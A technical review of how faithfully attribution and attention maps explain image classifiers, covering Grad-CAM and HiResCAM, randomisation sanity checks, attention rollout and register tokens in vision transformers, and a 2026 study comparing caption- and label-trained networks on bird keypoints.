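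Grad-CAM, CAM and HiResCAM give the same map, apart from scale, on networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, which include most ResNets and DenseNets. This mistake therefore can't occur with Grad-CAM at the last layer of the ResNet-50 networks that Won and colleagues compared, but it can on VGG-16.

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on photographs of 20 kinds of object, using a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 that they had modified to end in one dense layer without pooling. Only HiResCAM is exact on these networks, yet Grad-CAM matched the objects' outlines better, with an average IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM to be more focused on the object for most classes. For birds, they favoured Grad-CAM in 61% of their answers and HiResCAM in 26%, although HiResCAM's maps overlapped slightly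 more with the birds' outlines.

Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use overlap with an object to judge whether an explanation is correct. They accept that overlap can help to judge the network if the explanation method provably shows which locations the network used. That would be useful for comparing training methods, but "location" here means a cell in the last layer, which isn't the same as a place in the photograph.

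### Cells that draw on most of the image

In the masked VGG, HiResCAM always assigns zero attribution to the bottom 136 rows of the image, which make up 61% of its area. Only the bottom 54 rows are blind, so the other 82 can still change the output.

A cell's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. Each 3 by 3 filter draws on neighbouring cells in the layer below, and after each pooling step those neighbours are further apart in the image. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide and high, although neighbouring cells are centred only 16 pixels apart. The cells in the fifth row are centred about 72 pixels from the top, so they respond to pixels as far down as row 170, just above the blind strip.

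Upsampling does not account for this. It places a cell's value at the centre of its receptive field and blends it with those of neighbouring cells. The heat from a cell in the fifth row fades to zero at about pixel row 88, even if an animal's paw at pixel row 150 activated the cell.

The receptive field of a cell near the middle of the grid covers about three-quarters of the image. Pixels near the centre of the field usually have more influence than those at its edges, so the position of a hot cell is still a useful hint. But the map can't show which pixels in the field made the cell active.

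This matters when researchers read a map at a keypoint. Suppose a bird's beak is at row 200 of an image shown to the masked network. Grad-CAM may be high there, and a keypoint score would count that as evidence that the network uses the beak, although painting over the beak could not change the output. If the bird's feet are at row 130, HiResCAM will be zero there, although painting over them could change the output. With CAM on a ResNet, the value at the beak is the exact contribution of one cell, but that cell may also respond to the crown, the throat or a branch behind the bird. Averaging over thousands of photographs won't remove these errors, because the method and the architecture produce them in every image.

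Drawing the map from an earlier layer, where receptive fields are smaller, can give more precise positions. Zimmermann and Loho (2026) tested this in *Hidden Monotonicity* on VGG-16 with LayerCAM, which weights cells individually, like HiResCAM. In a deletion test, where lower scores are better, LayerCAM at an early layer scored 2.79, a random map 3.57 and Grad-CAM++ at the end of the convolutional layers 5.96. In the pointing game, scored on whole objects, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.83 and LayerCAM 0.80.

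The deletion result may exaggerate LayerCAM's advantage. Zimmermann and Loho tuned the choice of layer for LayerCAM, and deletion tests can favour scattered pixels over compact patches, as with the diseased leaves. This would also explain why the random map did so well. Moving to an earlier layer also gives up HiResCAM's guarantee, because when many layers follow, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes.

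### Replacing learned weights with random ones

An edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp changes in brightness, can produce a picture much like an attribution map, but it would outline a gull's beak in the same way for any network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed tests to find attribution methods with the same fault. If a method produces the same map before and after someone destroys what a network has learned, the map can't explain what the network learned.

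"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The first test started with maps that the trained network produced for a set of images. It then replaced the network's weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the last layer down, until every weight was random, and compared the new maps with the originals at each step. The second test randomised one layer at a time and left the others as they were.

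In a third test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of simple image datasets, such as handwritten digits, instead of randomising the weights. They trained networks on the shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training images. These networks could only guess on new images. The researchers then compared the networks' attribution maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

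Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed because randomising the weights changed their maps substantially. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by Grad-CAM's. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network and from a copy with random weights were almost indistinguishable.

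The online workers in the Grad-CAM paper judged the reliability of two networks from these two kinds of map. Guided backpropagation must depend on something in the weights, since it produced most of the gap between Mixup and ordinary training in Won and colleagues' alignment scores. But its maps are poor evidence of which features Mixup teaches, because they look nearly the same for a network with random weights.

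Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the pixel's value. Integrated Gradients does much the same, but averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank one and the photograph. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in both kinds of map after randomising several blocks. But when they kept the signs of the values, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

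### How to measure whether a map has changed

In *A Note about*, a reply to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo's group, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the apparent failure of Integrated Gradients to the way the group had compared the maps. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black. With a black starting image, Integrated Gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between maps. Even two sets of random positive numbers have a correlation above 0.8 if half of the entries in each are set to zero in the same places.

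Sundararajan and Taly found that the correlation fell to about 0.4 when they counted only the pixels that weren't black. They got almost the same figure by multiplying the digit by random numbers, so the remaining correlation came from the image, not the network. The correlation fell to zero when they included all pixels but kept the signs. The full study by Adebayo and colleagues reports correlations both with and without signs.

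The values of an Integrated Gradients map add up to the difference between the class scores for the photograph and the blank image. This total approached zero as Sundararajan and Taly randomised more layers, but normalisation also hid this change, because rescaling each map to the full range of brightness kept the pictures vivid. Adebayo and colleagues had rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this hides the total, but argue that it doesn't affect how people perceive the maps. That may be true of the shapes in a map, but a viewer can't tell that the randomised network gives the photograph and the blank image almost the same class score.

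Multiplying by the input also preserves the outline of the object. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) compared Integrated Gradients with and without this multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals was about half as high. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures patch by patch. The rank correlation was near zero for both versions, so two common measures led to different conclusions about the same maps. The experiment used only ten images, but the multiplication is the same for every image.

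The problem may affect other methods too. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) considers methods that meet three common requirements: the contributions add up to the change in output, features with no effect get zero, and the map of a sum of two networks is the sum of their maps. The paper shows that any such method gives the gradient × input map plus a correction. The correction is small if the network is close to linear, but many real networks may not be.

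SSIM has a more serious flaw, according to Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. For a patch in maps A and B, one of its two factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the values in the two patches are unrelated, the covariance is about zero and so is the SSIM. A method that returned pure noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score for sensitivity to the weights. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them pass.

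When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, Grad-CAM's maps changed as little as those of guided backpropagation, as measured by SSIM. Grad-CAM's reputation for passing this test therefore depends on the other measures and on how the maps look. Smooth maps with no negative values could easily stay similar under SSIM even if the hot region moves somewhat.

Binder and colleagues also compared the randomisation results with a masking test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class probability fell. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients, although all three had beaten it in the randomisation test. Because all the maps came from the same network, the network's robustness can't explain the result.

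### What random weights leave unchanged

Maps can also stay similar because the trained network and the random one respond to the same part of the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore made tasks in which a trained network should ignore some of what a random network responds to. In one, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the photograph from a chosen group of classes.

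Guided backpropagation then highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for the random one. It therefore passed the test it had failed on ordinary images. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps but report no similarity scores, so it isn't clear how reliably this happens. Even so, the examples contradict the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map must depend on the network, but warn that this requirement may be too weak for choosing between methods.

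The order of randomisation also matters, because when only the top layers are random, the lower layers still respond strongly to a bird and weakly to a plain sky. Binder and colleagues prove that random weights on top will usually preserve this difference. Suppose one group of activations is at least five times as strong as another of equal size, and the random weights give the strong group a positive total. By their formula, the weak group has about a 6% chance of matching or exceeding that total. A faithful map of a partly randomised network should therefore still resemble the original network's map to some extent.

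In a ResNet, skip connections carry each block's input past the block's layers and add it to their output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits remained strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. The attribution map barely changed, which was the correct result.

*How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* (2024) measures a layer's importance by randomising it and recording how far the network's output probabilities move. Randomising some layers barely changes the output, and which layers these are depends strongly on the training method. If randomising a layer changes the maps of a CutMix network more than those of an ordinary network, the CutMix network may simply rely more on that layer. Researchers who randomise single layers should therefore report the change in the output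 alongside the change in the map.

### Randomisation tests since 2024

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two repairs to the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). Smooth MPRT averages maps over noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, so it needs no similarity measure. It assumes that maps should be simpler for a trained network than for a random one, which is plausible but need not hold for every method.

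Many researchers still use something close to the original test. *Unifying VXAI* lists SSIM and correlation as the usual measures for heat maps. *Playing the network backward* (2026) omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' objections, and reports similarity after randomising every convolutional and linear layer, so no learned filters remain that could keep the maps similar. It still takes absolute values before computing the rank correlation, although Binder and colleagues recommend keeping the signs. It also has to set the similarity to zero by convention when a method returns a flat map, as two methods did on the fully randomised ResNet-50.

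*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new transformer layer by layer, finds low similarity between the maps from before and after, and infers that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test can't support that conclusion, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Any explanation of a trained network must meet that condition, but a map can meet it and still be wrong. For example, Grad-CAM's maps changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, yet Grad-CAM highlighted animals that the masked VGG could not see.

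Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to establish whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Comparing training recipes is also harder than passing the test, because a method may easily distinguish a trained network from a random one but miss the difference between a network that uses a bird's beak and one that uses its wings.

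## Vision transformers: attention maps and their outlier tokens

When a vision transformer classifies a photograph, it computes attention weights, which set how much information it takes from each patch. Researchers can display these weights as a heat map without computing gradients. The heat map seems to serve as a built-in attribution map, but in many cases its brightest spots lie on empty background.

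### Patches, tokens and attention

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates at each layer. It also adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch. The classifier's only input is the class token from the last layer, so any information used to identify a bird must reach that token.

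Tokens exchange information through attention. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, attention is

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

O = AV

where d is the length of a key. The attention matrix A has a row and a column for every token. Each row adds up to one, and row i gives the shares in which token i takes in the values of all the tokens. A layer has several heads, each of which does this calculation with its own queries, keys and values. A skip connection then adds the result to the token's old content, and a feed-forward layer processes each token separately.

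The simplest attention map averages the class token's row over the H heads of the last layer:

M(j) = (1/H) Σₕ Aₕ(class, j)

The 196 patch values then go back into a 14 by 14 grid. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call the idea behind this map the patch integration assumption. Under this assumption, the class token ends up as a weighted average of the patch features, so the weights show which patches its content came from.

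### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the token of a sky patch may hold information that it took from the bird in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace this information back to the input. Write Wₗ for the attention matrix of layer l, averaged over heads, and I for the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The identity represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content:

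Bₗ = ½Wₗ + ½I

R = B_L · … · B₂ · B₁

The map is the class token's row of R. Two layers and three tokens are enough to show how it works. Suppose one patch shows a bird and the other shows sky, and the attention weights are as follows. (The calculation needs only the class token's row from the second layer.)

| | From class token | From bird | From sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
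| Layer 1, bird token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, sky token | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, class token | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The last-layer map gives the sky 0.6 and the bird 0.2. For rollout, averaging with the identity turns the layer 1 rows into (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6), and the layer 2 row into (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Multiplying the matrices then gives:

Bird: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.28

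Sky: 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.24

The remaining 0.48 stays with the class token. Rollout ranks the bird above the sky because most of the sky token's new information came from the bird.

Neither map depends on the class, so a photograph of a gull beside a tern gets the same map whichever species the reader asks about. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* argues that such maps are still informative for CUB, where each image has one labelled bird. The maps can show where information came from, but not which information favoured one species over another.

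Gradient-weighted rollout brings in the class. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, set negative products to zero and average over heads:

Cₗ = meanₕ (∇Aₕ ⊙ Aₕ)⁺

The method starts with R = I and updates R to R + CₗR at each layer. In the example, suppose the gradient of the class score with respect to attention in layer 2 is 2 for the bird and −1 for the sky. The products are 0.4 and −0.6. Negative products are set to zero, so the layer adds 0.4 to the bird and nothing to the sky, which discards the evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM's ReLU does.

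The last-layer map and plain rollout also leave out the value vectors. If the sky token's values were all zero, an attention weight of 0.6 would add nothing to the class token, but both maps would still include that weight. Gradient weighting partly corrects this. The gradient for a token's weight is the dot product of that token's value vector and the gradient at the layer's output, so a zero value vector gives a zero gradient. But none of the three methods traces how the feed-forward layers transform the information. Plain rollout also gives the skip connection half the weight in every layer, however much the network uses it.

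Recent papers therefore make only modest claims for rollout. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, calls it "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified". *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses it to describe how attention passes information along, but warns that it does not show exactly how the tokens' contents evolve.

### Does attention explain the output?

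The dispute began with language models. Abnar and Zuidema cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, "Attention is not Explanation", and Serrano and Smith, who showed that attention weights need not match the importance of the input tokens. They also cite Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other side, and accept that attention can offer "plausible and meaningful interpretations", though in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, plausible interpretations need not be faithful.

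Abnar and Zuidema tested faithfulness on a small network that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the last layer's attention and 0.71 with rollout. The result did not carry over well to a larger language model that classifies texts as positive or negative, where the correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for the last layer's attention and 0.13 for rollout.

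In *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) compared attention maps for images with an earlier, more complicated version of their gradient-weighted method. They scored both by the area under the curve in deletion tests on ImageNet photographs, using ViT-B/16's accuracy instead of the class probability.

| Map | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) |
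|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.1 | 41.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 17.0 | 54.2 |

Rollout comes close to the more elaborate method, which is good evidence that attention weights contain information about what the network uses.

The gap is wider in *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026), which subtracts the first kind of area from the second. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27 and three methods that use gradients or relevance scores got 0.34 to 0.38. On VOC photographs containing objects of two classes, rollout fell to 0.15 while the others scored 0.40 to 0.46. Rollout produces a single map that can't show which object supports which class, which probably explains most of the drop.

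*Does Explainability Transfer?* reports rollout's worst result. On ViT-B/16, the hottest pixel in rollout's map fell inside the object's box in 64% of images, compared with 61% for a random point. Rollout scored lower than all 12 other methods on one of the benchmark's two faithfulness scores, although that score did not separate methods reliably. Its maps were the most stable when the researchers changed the image slightly, but they were also nearly flat, and a completely flat map would be perfectly stable.

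Grad-CAM hit the box in 93% of images in this benchmark, though it had done much worse than rollout in Chefer and colleagues' test. The two tests used different scores and different versions of Grad-CAM. Chefer and colleagues applied it to the class token's attention weights, whereas the benchmark applied it to the features of the patch tokens. A ranking of "attention" against "Grad-CAM" therefore depends on which versions and scores are used.

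The review *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still lists attention as explanation among the open research questions. Much of the disagreement is about scope, because attention weights are exact for one step of the calculation, but an attention map uses them as a summary of the whole network.

### Bright spots on empty background

DINO, a method for training vision transformers without labels, became known for attention maps that trace the main object. Its successor, DINOv2, produces better features for many tasks, but its maps have scattered bright spots. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to outlier tokens, whose norm is about ten times that of other tokens. In the largest DINOv2 network, 2.37% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. A reader comparing the two methods by their maps would probably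 conclude that DINO had taught its network to look at better features.

The outliers mostly appear on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as plain sky. Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training simple classifiers on single tokens. A classifier could tell a normal token's position in the image in 41.7% of cases, but an outlier's in only 22.8%. For naming the species in CUB photographs, the order was reversed:

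| Token used | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|
| Random normal patch token | 18.6% |
| Random outlier patch token | 84.9% |
| Class token | 91.3% |

A classifier can thus identify the bird species from a sky patch's token almost as well as from the class token. Darcet and colleagues infer that large networks learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole image. High attention on such a patch is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the sky itself. Aniraj and colleagues found a similar effect within the bird, where features at the wing encoded information about the head.

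Darcet and colleagues removed the outliers from the patches by training networks with a few additional tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are discarded at the end. ImageNet accuracy rose from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, stayed at 84.7% for DeiT-III, which is trained on labels, and fell from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP, which is trained to match images with text.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues repeated much of this work in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (March 2026). They confirmed that registers remove the bright spots from DINOv2's maps, with accuracy gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points across four network sizes. But they found outliers in small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP, which shows that a network need not be large to have them. In hierarchical transformers, which shrink the grid of patches from stage to stage, the kind of information the outliers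 stored varied by architecture.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also object that a bright spot in an attention map need not be a token with a large norm. The large DINOv2 network had bright spots on patches whose final norms were ordinary. This may be because they measured the norms after the last layer, where the largest norms in that network drop. An outlier could therefore attract attention in the last layer and have an ordinary norm after it.

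### Moving the spots out of the image

Networks trained separately with and without registers can differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the outliers. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) instead edited an already trained network while it ran.

Jiang and colleagues first looked for the source of the outliers. In the base-sized OpenCLIP network, large norms appear after the feed-forward block of layer 6, and the class token's attention to the same patches jumps soon afterwards. Fewer than ten of that block's neurons (its internal channels) had consistently high values at the outlier patches. To find such neurons automatically, Jiang and colleagues averaged the value of each neuron in the early layers over all outlier positions in a set of images and kept the neurons with the highest averages. They call these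 register neurons, and selected 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in the large DINOv2 network.

The edit has three steps:

1. Add one token, filled with zeros, to the tokens of the image.
2. For each register neuron, find its highest value at any token and copy it to the added token.
3. Set that neuron to zero at every other token.

The large norm and the attention then moved to the added token, and the bright spots disappeared from the map. The same method can put outliers on any chosen patches, and Jiang and colleagues used it to draw a heart on an attention map. Editing randomly chosen neurons did not move the outliers, even when the researchers gave those neurons the register neurons' high values.

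The table shows the scores before and after moving the outliers to the added token.

| | DINOv2 before | DINOv2 after | OpenCLIP before | OpenCLIP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy, linear classifier | 86.3% | 86.3% | 77.4% | 77.5% |
| ImageNet accuracy, matching images to class names | – | – | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Labelling the pixels of a scene, mean IoU | 48.2 | 49.1 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
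| Attention map against object outlines, mean IoU | 38.3 | 38.9 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| Attention map against object outlines, pixel accuracy | 87.6 | 87.6 | 76.0 | 74.2 |
| Finding objects without labels | 32.2 | 53.8 | 30.8 | 30.9 |

Accuracy at matching images to class names changed by less than a tenth of a point. Matching is the stricter of the two accuracy tests because it uses no newly trained classifier, which could compensate for small changes in the features. Jiang and colleagues also edited the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Its average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and the bright spots disappeared from the maps of attention between its answers and the image.

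### What the edit says about the original map

If the hottest cells can disappear from the image without changing accuracy, their position did not show what the network relied on. A bright spot on the sky, for example, would not be evidence that OpenCLIP recognises gulls by the sky.

The outliers affect the network's accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues set OpenCLIP's register neurons to zero without adding a token, accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a fixed key and value, averaged from the added token over 1,000 images, and accuracy returned to 71.3%. These vectors are the same for every photograph, so they can't describe the bird or the sky. An outlier token may store the species, as in Darcet and colleagues' test, but OpenCLIP evidently reaches the same accuracy without reading it from there. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*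 (2026) likewise treats tokens that attract a lot of attention as part of the network's computation, not just as noise.

An outlier's position does matter when it lands on an informative patch. OpenAI's CLIP can misclassify an object as whatever is written on it, and it made this error on 50.5% of a test set of about 1,000 photographs of labelled objects. When Jiang and colleagues moved outliers onto the patches containing the text, the rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the text. Becoming an outlier evidently erases a patch's content. The brightest cells in the original map may therefore mark the patches whose content the network uses least, although people read them as the ones it uses most.

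Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal outputs, however, because an edit could correct the predictions for some images and spoil as many others. The maps also improved less in measurements than in appearance. DINOv2's overlap with object outlines rose by only 0.6 points, perhaps because outliers fill so few cells. DINOv2 with trained registers scored 33.9 on the same measure, lower than the unedited network, but its pixel accuracy was higher, at 91.4. The large gain in finding objects comes from a method that compares patch features, so it doesn't measure the attention map.

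The experiment also gives reason to distrust only the bright spots. With min-max scaling, a single extreme value darkens every other cell, so some of the apparent cleaning may come from revealing a pattern over the bird that was already there.

### Clean maps that still mislead

*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot controller whose developers use attention maps to understand its failures. In the original network, the 12 most-attended cells received 31.9% of all the attention to the camera images. After the developers added registers and similar mechanisms partway through training, the maps followed the robot's grippers and the objects, including a bag of popcorn that the robot was reaching for. These maps look plausible, but they may not faithfully show what the controller relies on.

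Lappe and Giese found that clean maps can be badly wrong. They studied four sizes of DINOv2 trained with registers. In these networks, attention gives the class token a sum of two parts:

O(class) = Σ over patches aⱼvⱼ + Σ over registers aⱼvⱼ

where aⱼ is the attention weight of token j and vⱼ its value vector. The printed map shows only the weights in the first sum. Lappe and Giese restricted the last layer to one sum at a time and checked whether the result still placed the same images close together. In the two smaller networks, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly. In the two larger ones they did not, and in the largest the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

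For one photograph of a bird, the largest network's map was clean, but the patch part of the output had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output. A value near 0 means that the two were unrelated, while 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. Lappe and Giese acknowledge that the mismatch is not this extreme for all images. The network may still use information about the bird, since the registers could have collected it in earlier layers.

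Rescaling an attention map hides how little attention the patches receive. If the class token gives 0.9 of its attention to registers, 0.08 to a bird patch and 0.02 to a sky patch, a min-max scaled map of the two patches shows the bird at 1 and the sky at 0. Stating the total attention to patches, here 0.1, beside the map would warn the reader. That total would not help with the largest DINOv2 network without registers, where the skip connection supplies most of the class token's final content. The skip connection has no entry in the attention matrix, so Lappe and Giese had to compare the norms of its contribution and the patches' contribution.

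## Captions against class labels: a 2026 comparison on bird parts

A class label gives only the species name, whereas a caption may mention a red crown or a yellow belly. Training on captions might therefore teach a network to use the parts of a bird more and its surroundings less. Kibria and Lafond (2026) tested this in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*. They drew rollout maps for vision transformers trained on labels or captions and scored them against CUB's keypoints and bird outlines. The networks trained on captions scored better on all three measures of location but were slightly less accurate at naming the species.

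### Two routes to the same classifier

Kibria and Lafond made two copies of a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet. In the first stage, they trained one copy to classify species and the other to help GPT-2, a small language model, write captions. They connected GPT-2 to the second copy through new layers that pass it information from the image network, and trained the image network and the new layers but left the rest of GPT-2 unchanged. In the second stage, they removed GPT-2 and trained both copies to classify species for five passes through the training images, with the same settings.

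They repeated the whole procedure with three seeds and tested the networks on 2,882 photographs, about half of CUB's usual test set. The label networks averaged 85.7% accuracy and the caption networks 84.7%, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

The captions come from *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* (Reed, Akata and colleagues, 2016). The researchers paid online workers to write ten one-sentence descriptions of each photograph. They told the workers to describe only the bird's appearance, without naming the species or mentioning the background, and showed them a diagram of a bird with its parts labelled, so the captions mention many of the parts that CUB marks with keypoints, such as the belly, crown and beak. A caption network's map may highlight these parts because the network learned to describe them from the captions, even if it relies on them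 no more than a label network does when telling species apart.

The label copy also had more label training than the caption copy, with ten passes rather than five. It was already 84.5% accurate after the first stage and barely improved during the second. The caption copy started the second stage at 3.7% and was still improving in the final pass. A difference between their maps could therefore come from the captions or from the caption copy having less label training. Scoring the label copy's maps after the first stage, when it too had completed five passes, could help separate these explanations, but the paper reports map scores only for the final networks.

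### Three scores for the location of the heat

The keypoint emphasis ratio compares the annotated parts with the rest of the bird:

R = (mean attribution in circles around the keypoints) / (mean attribution over the rest of the bird)

Kibria and Lafond compute the numerator by averaging the map within each circle and then averaging over the circles. A ratio above 1 means the map has higher values near the keypoints than elsewhere on the bird.

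The background fraction is the share of all attribution that lies outside the bird's outline:

F = (total attribution on the background) / (total attribution in the image)

The earth mover's distance (EMD) measures how far the heat in an attribution map must move to match the keypoints. Kibria and Lafond place a soft blob on each keypoint, cut off whatever falls outside the bird, and scale both this picture and the attribution map to a total of one. The EMD is the smallest possible sum of amount moved times distance. Heat in a far corner therefore adds much more to the EMD than the same amount of heat just beside a keypoint.

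A strip of six cells shows how the scores differ. The bird covers three cells, its keypoints are at the beak and the wing, and each circle covers one cell. For the EMD, half of the target lies on each keypoint.

| | Sky | Beak | Breast | Wing | Branch | Leaves | Ratio | Background | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Map B | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

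In map A, the keypoints average 2.5 and the breast has 2, so the ratio is 1.25. The background holds 3 of the 10 units. In map B, the branch has the highest value of any cell, but the ratio is still 1.25 because it excludes everything outside the bird. A high ratio is therefore evidence of attention to the bird's parts only when the background fraction is also low.

Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, which avoids one problem with DELTA's keypoint score. But adding a constant to every value changes it, so the ratio depends on normalisation. Kibria and Lafond use maps scaled to the range 0 to 1 but don't give the formula. Suppose they used min-max normalisation and the original values were 3, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 2. Subtracting the minimum gives map A. If the original value for the leaves drops from 2 to 0, the minimum is 0 and nothing is subtracted, so the ratio falls from 1.25 to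 1.125. The background fraction rises from 0.30 to 0.35, even though the only change to the original values was less heat on the background.

Scores based on ranks don't have this problem. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measures the share of visible keypoints that fall in the hottest 10% of a map. The attention maps of a small DINO network scored 63.5%, compared with about 10% for a random map. But the score depends partly on how the map is produced. It rose to 70.8% when the researchers produced the attention map at a finer resolution without changing the network's weights.

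The size of the circles matters too. The paper's formula for the radius would give one pixel at every setting, because it multiplies two numbers no greater than 1 and then applies a minimum of 1. The ratios in the appendix change with the setting, so the code must use something else. For one seed, they are:

| Circle size setting | Rollout, labels | Rollout, captions | Gradient-weighted, labels | Gradient-weighted, captions |
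|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.070 | 1.084 | 1.110 | 1.173 |
| 0.25 (used in the study) | 1.099 | 1.114 | 1.155 | 1.236 |
| 0.35 | 1.134 | 1.154 | 1.216 | 1.316 |
| 0.50 | 1.199 | 1.225 | 1.337 | 1.464 |

The caption network leads at every circle size, so the choice of radius doesn't decide the comparison. However, the ratio rises with larger circles, whereas it should fall if the maps had sharp peaks at the keypoints, because larger circles take in more of the surrounding area. The rise is probably due to large circles leaving only the edges of the bird in the denominator. A map that is strongest in the middle of the bird and fades towards its outline could therefore score above 1 without following the parts.

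### What the networks scored

The table gives averages over the three seeds. The last two rows give the areas under the curves for covering patches from a map's highest-ranked to its lowest, or the reverse.

| | Gradient-weighted, labels | Gradient-weighted, captions | Rollout, labels | Rollout, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint emphasis ratio | 1.134 | 1.225 | 1.102 | 1.113 |
| Background fraction | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
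| EMD | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.142 | 0.133 |
| Highest-ranked first | 0.176 | 0.133 | 0.120 | 0.090 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.772 | 0.705 | 0.782 | 0.714 |

The caption networks' lead in the keypoint ratio is eight times as large with gradient weighting as with plain rollout. With plain rollout, the areas around the keypoints are 10% hotter than the rest of the bird for the label networks and 11% hotter for the caption networks, a difference few people could see in a picture.

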